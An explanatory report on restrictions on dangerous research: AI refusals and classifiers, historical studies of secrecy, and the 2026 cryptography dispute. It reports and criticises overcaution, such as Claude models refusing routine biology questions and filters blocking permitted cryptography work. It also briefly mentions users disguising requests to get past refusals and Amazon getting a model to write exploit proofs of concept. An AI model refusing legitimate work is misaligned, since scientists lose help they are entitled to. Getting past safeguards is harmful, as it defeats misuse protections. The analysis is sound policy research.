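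A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), examines how the scheme would have worked in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide whether an outbreak is significant, and this may not be clear in the first weeks, when the sequences are most urgently needed.

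### Refusals, classifiers and verified users

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse certain requests, but users may get around this by disguising what they want. Many companies therefore add classifiers, which are separate programs that read a conversation and flag or block it. A company can also forbid a whole line of work. Anthropic, for example, banned the development of new cryptographic attacks in December 2026.

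These limits are imperfect. Anthropic has argued that no company can currently prevent every trick for getting around them, so it tries to ensure that the tricks that remain work only in narrow cases or take a lot of effort to find.

A verified-user programme relaxes the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting these tools by risk and sets out criteria for identifying legitimate users. Project Glasswing was a programme of this kind for software security. OpenAI has since started one in biology, Rosalind Biodefense, for trusted developers and government partners working on pandemic defence.

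Trump and colleagues support such programmes but worry about whom companies will trust. Glasswing's partners were mostly organisations with large security teams and close ties to Anthropic. Expertise in biology is far more scattered, and a programme that chose partners by prestige would leave out many of those who could reduce the risk, such as diagnostic laboratories, animal health authorities and scientists in countries where outbreaks are likely. Trump and colleagues also think a restricted period should end when defenders have finished a particular job, such as updating the screening of DNA orders. An American executive order of June 2026 instead invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a release. The order concerns cybersecurity, and Trump and colleagues consider 30 days a poor measure of whether biologists are ready.

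Identity checks also can't reveal what somebody intends. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which users had hidden the purpose of research that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that all of the users were working scientists. Some might well have passed a check of their qualifications and employer.

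### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented classifier is the nuclear weapons one, which Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the American stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Anthropic's models. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from those about reactors, medicine or policy, and kept the list's security classification low enough that they could share it.

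Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Testing it on real conversations would have meant showing users' private messages to the government, so the company generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

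Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of harmless prompts in the long run (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To show that the true rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test the classifier on about 3,000 harmless prompts without it making a mistake.

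The classifier flagged some innocent conversations when Anthropic tried it on a share of its real traffic. News from the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier mislabelled some of their questions as attempts at misuse. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but testers who write deliberately alarming prompts are probably easier to catch than a careful weapons scientist.

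### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Most of the prompts in the nuclear test were dangerous, but hardly any are in real traffic, so most of the prompts that even a very good filter flags there are harmless.

Suppose that users send 10 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 legitimate ones. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests stops 95. If it wrongly flags just 0.1% of the legitimate requests, it also stops about 10,000 of those, or about 105 for each harmful request. In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, the number of legitimate requests stopped for each harmful one is

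f(1 − b)/(d·b)

Raising the detection rate d to 100% lowers the number of false alarms per harmful request caught only from 105 to 100, while cutting the false-positive rate f to 0.01% lowers it to about 10.5. Overall accuracy is useless for judging the filter, because one that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that a slower, more careful program reviews everything the filter has flagged, clears 95% of the legitimate requests and keeps 95% of the harmful ones flagged. About 500 legitimate requests and 90 harmful ones remain, or between five and six to one. This assumes that the two programs make different mistakes. Exempting verified users from the filter would also halve the number of false alarms if those users send half of the legitimate requests and none of the harmful ones.

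Whether it is worth refusing 105 students to block one harmful request depends on the stakes. If that request would have led to an epidemic, refusing the students does very little harm by comparison. But most harmful requests wouldn't lead to anything like an epidemic, and somebody who is refused can rephrase the request or try another model.

The false alarms are also spread unevenly across fields. If biology makes up 1% of the 10 million requests and all 10,000 false alarms are about biology, the filter wrongly stops 10% of biology requests. A company could truthfully report that it wrongly refuses one request in a thousand while biologists find the model very frustrating to use.

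The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which requests are harmful. McPhillips reports that over 30 days Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that looked worrying, but couldn't be certain whether the people behind them meant harm or were doing legitimate science. In one, someone asked for help with a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible. A funder might have approved the same proposal a few weeks later.

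### Scientists and security experts who are refused

Many biologists complain that models refuse routine questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes test questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus had refused, including one about the structure of DNA. In the same week, the model freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. This inconsistency is arguably worse than strictness because it inconveniences scientists without reliably preventing misuse.

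The researcher and a colleague then gave several models a real question about a laboratory method that removes human cells from patients' samples so that the DNA of microbes is easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, and all four open-weight models answered. The colleague, an expert in the method, graded the answers. The best two, both from open-weight models, scored 85%, and Opus 5's scored 75%.

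This was one question, chosen by somebody who was already frustrated, so we can't infer from it how often models refuse scientists. We can't infer that from the other complaints either, since people rarely write blog posts about questions that a model answered. There seems to be no good public measurement of refusals across ordinary scientific work. The companies have the records to produce one, and a regularly published figure for biology alone would be much more informative than a classifier's accuracy on artificial prompts.

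Restrictions are difficult in software security because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* describes a dispute over Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to which the American government restricted access. Amazon had reportedly found a way to make Fable write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Attackers can use these, but security teams also need them to understand a flaw and check their repair. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

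The signatories were defending their own tools, but Moussouris's point is hard to answer. A filter based only on a request's text cannot distinguish between two people who send the same request, so the company has to know who is asking. Removing the ability by cutting material from the training data would be worse for defenders, because no identity check could then restore it.

### What open-weight models leave uncontrolled

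When a closed model refuses a question, the user can ask an open-weight model instead, so refusals can protect only against what open models can't yet do. Refusing the question about patients' samples protected nobody, because the open models gave better answers than Opus 5. Companies would do better to save their strictest safeguards for the few tasks at which their own models are well ahead of open ones. Even there, the benefit lasts only as long as the lead, which in hacking is months.

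Open models are weaker at some of the most dangerous tasks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. But Britain's AI Security Institute warned that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

When scientists switch to an open model, companies also lose the ability to see their work. Anthropic could find those 35 research efforts only because they ran on its computers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily and that no law limits such use. If needless refusals drive biologists away, a company will have fewer false alarms, but it will also see less of the research it might have had good reason to question.

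Data exclusion is the only restriction that stays with a model after someone downloads it, and for now it is voluntary. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test its customers may care about, and a competitor could decide not to. The levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues would take part of that decision away from developers, at least for new data on viruses. An equivalent for software is hard to imagine, because models learn to find flaws partly from the same public code they need to learn programming.

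## What restrictions have cost research

When an AI model refuses to help a scientist, the scientist may lose ten minutes or a whole project, and it is hard to find out which. The effects of older restrictions are better documented. Economists have traced what happened after a patent office kept inventions secret and after a war cut scientists off from colleagues abroad. Policy researchers have done the same for restrictions on laboratories that study dangerous germs. All of them had to compare the people or inventions affected with similar ones that escaped the restriction, because research can slow down for many other reasons.

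### Inventions kept secret in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 of those filed, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) explains that any one of four agencies could trigger an order and that inventors had no right of appeal. In November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders at once.

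Because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, Gross compared patents kept secret for longer with those kept secret for less time, rather than simply comparing secret patents with public ones. An application from 1940 might stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, and Gross measured each against public patents of the same type and year. Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not restricted showed no such pattern, so secrecy was probably the cause. The gap came mainly from inventions three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work but did not permanently suppress the original ideas.

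However, the effect disappears in the full sample, which includes the government's contractors. The patent office also did not print citations until 1947, so any follow-on work it published before then is missing.

Firms also moved away from areas where their patent applications had become secret. After adjusting for pre-war patenting, a firm whose wartime applications in an area had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than a firm with hardly any secret applications. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap was 67 points. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts that this was the main reason, because large firms would be more likely to do this and the gap was largest among small firms.

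Gross tested whether secret inventions reached customers by searching the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The search covered only one company, and others may have sold products that served the same purpose.

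The secrecy seems to have worked. New words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new words in books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. But the armed forces were also keeping their own secrets, so we can't credit the patent orders with the whole effect. We also can't tell from published books and patents what German spies knew.

More recently, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) found a larger effect in peacetime. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, they studied American secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they counted citations to the older patents that the secret inventions built on. They matched 1,313 of these older patents with 3,176 others of the same class and year that had been cited equally often before the order. While the orders were in force (4.1 years on average),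 the 1,313 patents led to 40% fewer follow-on inventions than the matched patents, and the shortfall continued afterwards.

This compares secrecy with openness, which is closer to the choice a discoverer faces than Gross's comparison of long and short secrecy. Its weakness is that officials don't choose at random which inventions to keep secret. Two older patents can look equally promising even though an official has good reason to think one of them will lead to more sensitive work, and sensitive areas may develop differently even without secrecy.

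### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp, in which Germany was the scientific leader. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) finds that the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to home research. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research fell much less, so the drop probably happened because scientists hadn't seen the new papers, not because they refused to cite them out of patriotism.

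Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, comparing fields that had relied on a wartime enemy's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on German research, unlike American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations.

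War disrupts science in many other ways, but the result held when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the scientists who relied on foreign research hadn't died in unusual numbers. But the study can't separate the effect of losing journals from that of losing letters, visits and arguments. Losing contact with a whole country is also far more drastic than losing access to a few dangerous papers.

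Dependence on the most-cited 1% of foreign papers did about twice as much damage as dependence on the top 3% or 5%. Withholding only a few findings could therefore do a lot of damage if they are among the best in their field.

### American rules on dangerous pathogens

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, American laws limited who could possess certain pathogens and required registration, background checks and detailed records. These are controls on materials and people more than on information, but they too determine who can do research. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared papers per million dollars of American research funding before and after 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the figures in the first two columns:

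| Subject of the research | Papers per $1 million, before | Papers per $1 million, after | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The cost per paper also rose for the control. Dividing by that increase gives a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola, fairer estimates than the fivefold and twofold increases the researchers publicised.

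Even the smaller numbers probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for research on these agents rose sharply after the attacks, and such an increase pays for new laboratories and for training new researchers well before it produces papers. Some of the work may also have led to vaccines or detectors instead of publications. *Klebsiella* is a poor control for these effects because it presumably had no similar rise in funding.

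Scientists said the rules slowed their work. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some said it took twice as long. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, needed about a month to gain access to a top-security laboratory. By 2010, newcomers needed six to nine months. Hensley also spent nine months trying to obtain a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the virus.

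Other feared effects didn't appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that American scientists didn't leave the field in large numbers, and that control of access to it didn't become concentrated in a few institutions. The total number of papers rose, evidently because generous funding can make up for a lot of inefficiency, at least while the funding lasts.

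### Four costs of restriction

Slower follow-on work is by far the best-documented harm from restrictions. The patent studies measure it directly, and the wartime study shows that it can affect whole fields.

Undetected errors are harder to count. In the botulinum case described earlier, secrecy made a mistake harder to find. AI-designed proteins raise a similar problem. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that predictions of what new proteins do will be less accurate if biosecurity concerns keep scientists from testing the proteins. He suggested doing the risky tests in tightly controlled government facilities. That would catch some errors, but outsiders would have to trust the government's account of the results.

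Secrecy obviously leads to duplicated effort, but there is surprisingly little evidence of how much. The NSA probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers, years before academics rediscovered it. But Iaria and colleagues found that the titles of papers from the two sides in the First World War became less alike after 1914. If scientists had mostly been repeating each other's work, the titles would probably have stayed similar. Titles are a crude guide, but the larger loss may have been research that would have combined both sides' ideas.

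Restrictions also favour large, established organisations. The small firms in Gross's study lost most, and Gross points out that an established company may even gain when secrecy holds back its rivals. Among scientists, however, the most productive suffered the largest absolute losses after 1914. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the workshop that excluding viral data had made the company's protein model ESM3 less valuable to vaccine developers, and that the company would reconsider the exclusion for future models. A large drug company could perhaps train a replacement, but a university laboratory probably couldn't.

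### Openness as a security advantage

These losses matter for security as well as for science. If outsiders can examine a cipher, they may find its weaknesses before a spy does. Anthropic could attack HAWK only because its designers had published it. Some cryptographers made this argument against the December 2026 restrictions.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a broader version of this argument about institutions. He thought that secrecy could work well for a short time under the pressure of war, as in the Manhattan Project, but that organisations which stay secret for decades become worse at their jobs. They might, because secrecy hides waste and incompetence from anyone who could complain. The claim of steady decline is less convincing, since the NSA has worked in secret for more than seventy years without an obvious collapse in ability, although its large budget may have masked some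 of the damage.

The best reply to the case for openness is that a discoverer can keep much of the benefit by telling the right people, as Anthropic did with HAWK's designers. Gross's results offer some support. Government contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with trustworthy suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on work for their patents. But the contractors also had a wealthy customer in the government, so we can't be sure that sharing explains the result.

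Selective disclosure also reaches only the people the discoverer thinks to tell. A researcher who found that fish oil thins the blood would not have known to send the result to doctors who treat cold fingers. In the peacetime patent study, follow-on inventions fell by a similar amount among firms outside the defence industry, which an agency worried about weapons would have had little reason to include in a selective disclosure. This approach is therefore a good substitute for openness when a known group of people needs to make a particular repair, but a much poorer one when the finding is a general method that might be useful almost anywhere.

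### When AI does the research

None of these studies involved AI, so the following points are inferences from them.

AI should make duplicated research cheaper. If a withheld attack costs $100,000 to find again, five groups that each rediscover it waste half a million dollars, which is little compared with five teams of cryptanalysts working for years. But researchers still have to check each group's result, so more of the waste would be their time, which is still scarce. If each check took as long as the one on the AES attack, the five groups would spend nearly ten researcher-months confirming the same fact.

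The shortage of reviewers also makes undetected errors more likely. A withheld result has fewer potential reviewers, and they may have hundreds of other AI-generated results to read. Sharing a result with ten trusted experts achieves little if none of them has a month to check it.

Delays may also do more harm. If AI doubles the pace of a field, four years of secrecy hold back as much follow-on work as eight years would have before. But other researchers would also rediscover results faster, so many secrets would probably end sooner.

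Refusals hinder more research when more people use the model. At the end of 2012, the American pathogen rules covered a little over 13,000 people at about 400 registered facilities. A popular model's biology filter applies to everyone who asks it about biology, including people in neighbouring fields who set off false alarms. Even the pathogen rules seem to have affected related work that they didn't target. Dias and colleagues found that American scientists collaborated less with foreigners on anthrax research that didn't require live, dangerous bacteria. A model used in every laboratory could make far more scientists cautious in this way, though a scientist can switch models far more easily than move to a country with different laws.

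Researchers could test this with the method that Iaria and colleagues used. When a company tightens a filter on a known date, they could compare fields that had relied heavily on its model with fields that had hardly used it. If output then fell in the heavy-use fields relative to the others, and the gap was larger for topics close to the filter's target, refusals would be a likely cause. The company would have to release figures on who had used the model for what, while protecting its users' privacy.

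### Research lost and harm prevented

These studies can't settle whether the restrictions prevented enough harm to justify the lost research, because prevented harm is much harder to measure. Lost research can be detected by comparing how much different fields publish, but the absence of an attack doesn't show whether a rule prevented one or nobody was planning one.

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, using a false letterhead. Morse writes that no law at the time prohibited him from acquiring them. The supplier sent the vials, and the authorities found out only because Harris called to complain that they were late. The rules that followed make such orders much harder, but nobody knows how many people they have deterred or what those people would have done.

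Better data won't help much, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion a year in lost research and guards against a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The restriction is worth it if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than 1 in 10,000. No plausible study could detect a change that small, because it would need many thousands of years of records. People have to estimate the change from arguments about attackers, and they can reach almost any answer by choosing different assumptions.

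The lost research might have prevented harm. Morse cites a warning by Casadevall and Relman that the pathogen rules could hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. If a restriction delays a vaccine, the $1 billion figure does not include the harm to people who fall ill in the meantime, and the restriction could raise the risk it was meant to lower.

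## Cryptography in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and the American government used or considered almost every restriction described so far, all in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld findings from the public, shared them first with selected people, and stopped their models from helping with similar work. The NSA reportedly asked for a pause in the research and drafted rules for anyone who continued it. The dispute is mainly about public-key encryption, which many organisations will need years to replace.

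### What public-key encryption protects

Two computers that have never shared a secret need a way to agree on one while other people may be listening. In a toy version of a common method, both sides openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One side privately chooses 3, works out 5^3 = 125, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 10. The other privately chooses 7 and sends the remainder of 5^7, which is 17. The first side then raises 17 to the power 3, the second raises 10 to the power 7, and both get the same remainder, 14, as their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 10 and 17, but needs one of the private numbers to work out the secret.

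With numbers this small, the eavesdropper can try every possible private number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or, in elliptic-curve cryptography, do similar calculations with points on a curve. Nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the private number, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. A mathematical shortcut would endanger every program that uses the method, however carefully written.

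Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its maker. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and a city's electrical grid among the things cryptography protects.

A large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key methods now in use. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the replacements as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such a machine. They run on ordinary computers, and NIST has standardised several, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

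Migration means finding and replacing every use of the old methods in a system. A browser maker can do much of this in an update. But some devices check their software with a signature method built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that owners may have to replace these devices. The agency also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

The American government was pushing for migration to quantum-resistant encryption before it said anything publicly about AI. Around the start of October, the NSA, acting under an executive order, announced measures to protect national security systems from quantum computers. Those systems already had a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

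### From private talks to a public warning

Some of what happened in 2026 is on the public record, and some of it rests on people who wouldn't give reporters their names:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | Anthropic tells HAWK's designers about its attack, then publishes it | Public statement |
| Summer | AI companies and the NSA begin private talks | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One unnamed source |
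| November | Google stops its research, and OpenAI pauses at about the same time | Unnamed sources |
| 16 November | Anthropic shows new results on lattices to several cryptographers | Public statement |
| 28–29 November | The Cryptography Incident Review Group becomes public | Public statement |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice results, and the group assesses them | Public statements |
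| 2 December | American agencies warn of weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Public statements |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say that they found such weaknesses | Public statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering new rules | Two unnamed sources |
| 8 December | Anthropic bans work on new attacks, and the NSA denies slowing progress | Public statements |

Most of what outsiders know about the summer talks comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

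The dates of the pauses come from a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic and Google didn't respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred the agency to the joint statement of 5 December, which doesn't mention a pause.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Anthropic disclosed its lattice results to selected experts two weeks before publishing them. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve.

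Several of them belonged to a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that it had 21 members from universities, research institutions and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, all serving in a personal capacity. The group advises on how to disclose an attack and warn the people affected, but it didn't explain on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, who announced the group, works at Anthropic and had to clarify that it was independent.

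The announcement fed rumours that had been spreading for days. *Nature* had published a speculative story on 26 November, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase had said that it knew of no immediate practical threat. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that people took a group created to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe. The rumours had some basis, since Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed a week later that they had undisclosed findings about cryptography in use. The most dramatic rumour, of a fast method for factoring large numbers that would break the widely used RSA system, remained unconfirmed.

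CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) was reassuring about the lattice results. The main result is an attack that requires a large quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time. Roughly, the number of steps is n raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of n, where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice. If the power were exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. If the number of steps instead doubled each time n rose by one, it would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. Making n larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

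But the real formula has far larger constants. Both standards use n = 256, and CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even their smallest versions. Older attacks need vastly less work and are still far from feasible. Stronger versions of the standards add more parts but keep n at 256, so the new attack is no more competitive against them.

CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but nobody knows whether it will threaten the standards. CIRG advises organisations to keep migrating, choose the strongest version they can run, and combine methods based on different mathematics so that one discovery can't defeat them all. It also urges AI companies to share what they tried, how much effort they put into each system and which systems they couldn't break. Outsiders who hear only about successful attacks can't tell a strong system from one that nobody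 has attacked very hard.

### The warning and the joint statement

On 2 December the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the statement described recent discoveries by AI companies affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their migration and told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Eight large technology companies backed the faster migration. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

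The agencies did not identify the weak systems. Bitcoin, which depends on public-key signatures, fell sharply in price. Google and Mozilla announced that they would switch to newer encryption sooner.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the discoveries were theirs. Each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them and the method must be replaced. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and aren't affected. The findings are also unrelated to the lattice papers.

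The companies did not name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They had planned to spend several years migrating their own systems, but now expect to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done earlier.

Keeping the names secret harms defenders less here than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because someone migrating to post-quantum standards can replace all the old public-key methods without knowing which one is weak. But an organisation with few engineers can't replace everything at once, and would like to know where to start. The cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian similarly complained in Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) that the migration shouldn't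 have happened in such a rush and that the government should provide much clearer information.

### Reported NSA proposals and conflicting accounts

According to Reuters' two sources, the NSA has shown AI companies proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. No existing American law clearly covers a private company's attack on an encryption method, and the litigation over Daniel Bernstein's program shows how a licensing scheme could face problems in court.

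Accounts of what has happened so far don't fully agree. Reuters' sources say all three companies paused, but VandeHei says it's unclear whether all of them did. The companies describe close consultation over timing, whereas VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than they had expected. Democracy Now! states as fact that the NSA has "directed" the companies to limit their research, and adds that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research. Reuters more cautiously describes a request to the companies and a set of proposals, and its account is probably the safer one to rely on.

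Anthropic's reported pause from October is also slightly odd, since the company shared its lattice results in mid-November and published them at the end of the month. It may well have finished the research before pausing.

The NSA responded on 8 December. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), it said that it works with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied trying to slow technological progress. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) treats this as a rebuttal of the reports about a pause. But the denial and the reports could both be true. An agency could ask three companies to stop work on one kind of mathematics without slowing AI in general, and might do so to leave spies less to steal.

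Grubbs also cites two newspaper reports. The *Financial Times* wrote that the NSA had asked for any further work to stay within small teams that cooperate with the agency. *The New York Times* identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern, which the companies had not confirmed when they issued their statement.

### Anthropic's ban on new attacks

Anthropic's ban is public, so its terms are much clearer. The company's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* prohibits customers from using its models to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems it depends on. Filters on Anthropic's three leading models enforce the rule. The filters cover attacks on current standards, their post-quantum replacements and the design of secure communication protocols.

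Customers can still add encryption to an app, look for mistakes in cryptographic code and replace outdated methods, so most programmers will not notice the filters. Researchers get no exemption, however, and the filters apply even to customers in Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity. Most of the schemes described earlier give more access to people who pass a check, but here Anthropic has decided that nobody outside the company should have this ability.

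The ban resembles the third reported proposal, which was to limit commercial users. Anthropic doesn't say that the NSA asked for the ban, and gives the growing mathematical ability of its models as the reason.

Anthropic expects the filters to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but it has published no figure for cryptographers alone. Because cryptography is a small field, the filters could affect a much larger share of its research sessions. As a hypothetical example, if one session in 10,000 involved cryptography research, 10 million sessions would include 1,000 of them. The filters would affect up to 600 sessions in total, which could be as much as 60% of the cryptography research if all the affected sessions were in that field.

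Some researchers had requests refused even before the announcement. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports hearing from colleagues that models had refused to help with ordinary academic work, in some cases work the same models would have done a few weeks earlier. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a committed opponent of the restrictions, but Anthropic acknowledges that its filters may block permitted work.

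### The case for a government role

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said on a podcast that code-breaking is a "huge national security issue" and that encryption is something of a special case. He thinks the government is right to decide how this research proceeds and who sees the results at each stage.

There are good reasons for this view. An AI company can't easily find out which military systems use a weak method or whether a foreign intelligence service already knows about the weakness, but the NSA may know both. VandeHei approves of the NSA's early involvement, arguing that it is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Without the agency's involvement, AI companies would guard their findings alone, and a stolen attack could be worse than a published one because the victims wouldn't know about it.

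Grubbs recounts that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further on 8 December and suggested that perhaps only government bodies and national laboratories should have some dangerous AI capabilities, such as code-breaking. Smith also wants compulsory government tests for advanced models, and wants cloud companies to check who their customers are.

Smith's idea would be hard to carry out because the July attacks came from a general model that also writes software and proves theorems. A company can't separate that model's ability to break encryption and hand it to a national laboratory. To reserve the ability for the government, companies would have to withhold their best models from everybody else or filter requests, and a filter strict enough to stop a clever attacker would also block a lot of mathematics.

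Altman is right that the government has a strong interest in encryption, but it may want to exploit flaws in it as well as repair them. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites the Snowden leaks of 2013, which exposed the NSA's secret efforts to undermine cryptography, including its influence over a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST then withdrew the algorithm, and confidence in the government's role suffered.

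Giving the NSA a first look would be easier to defend if the agency had to share that access. The rule could require companies to inform a defensive agency such as CISA at the same time, and it could set a deadline for telling users. The reported proposals include no such deadline.

### The case against broad limits

Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argues that limiting the search for weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed to attack. His other historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held the keys so they could read messages when authorised. The computer scientist Matt Blaze then found a serious vulnerability in the system, and the government eventually abandoned the chip. The episode shows an independent researcher finding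 a flaw in something the government had presented as safe, although it concerned access to messages rather than limits on research.

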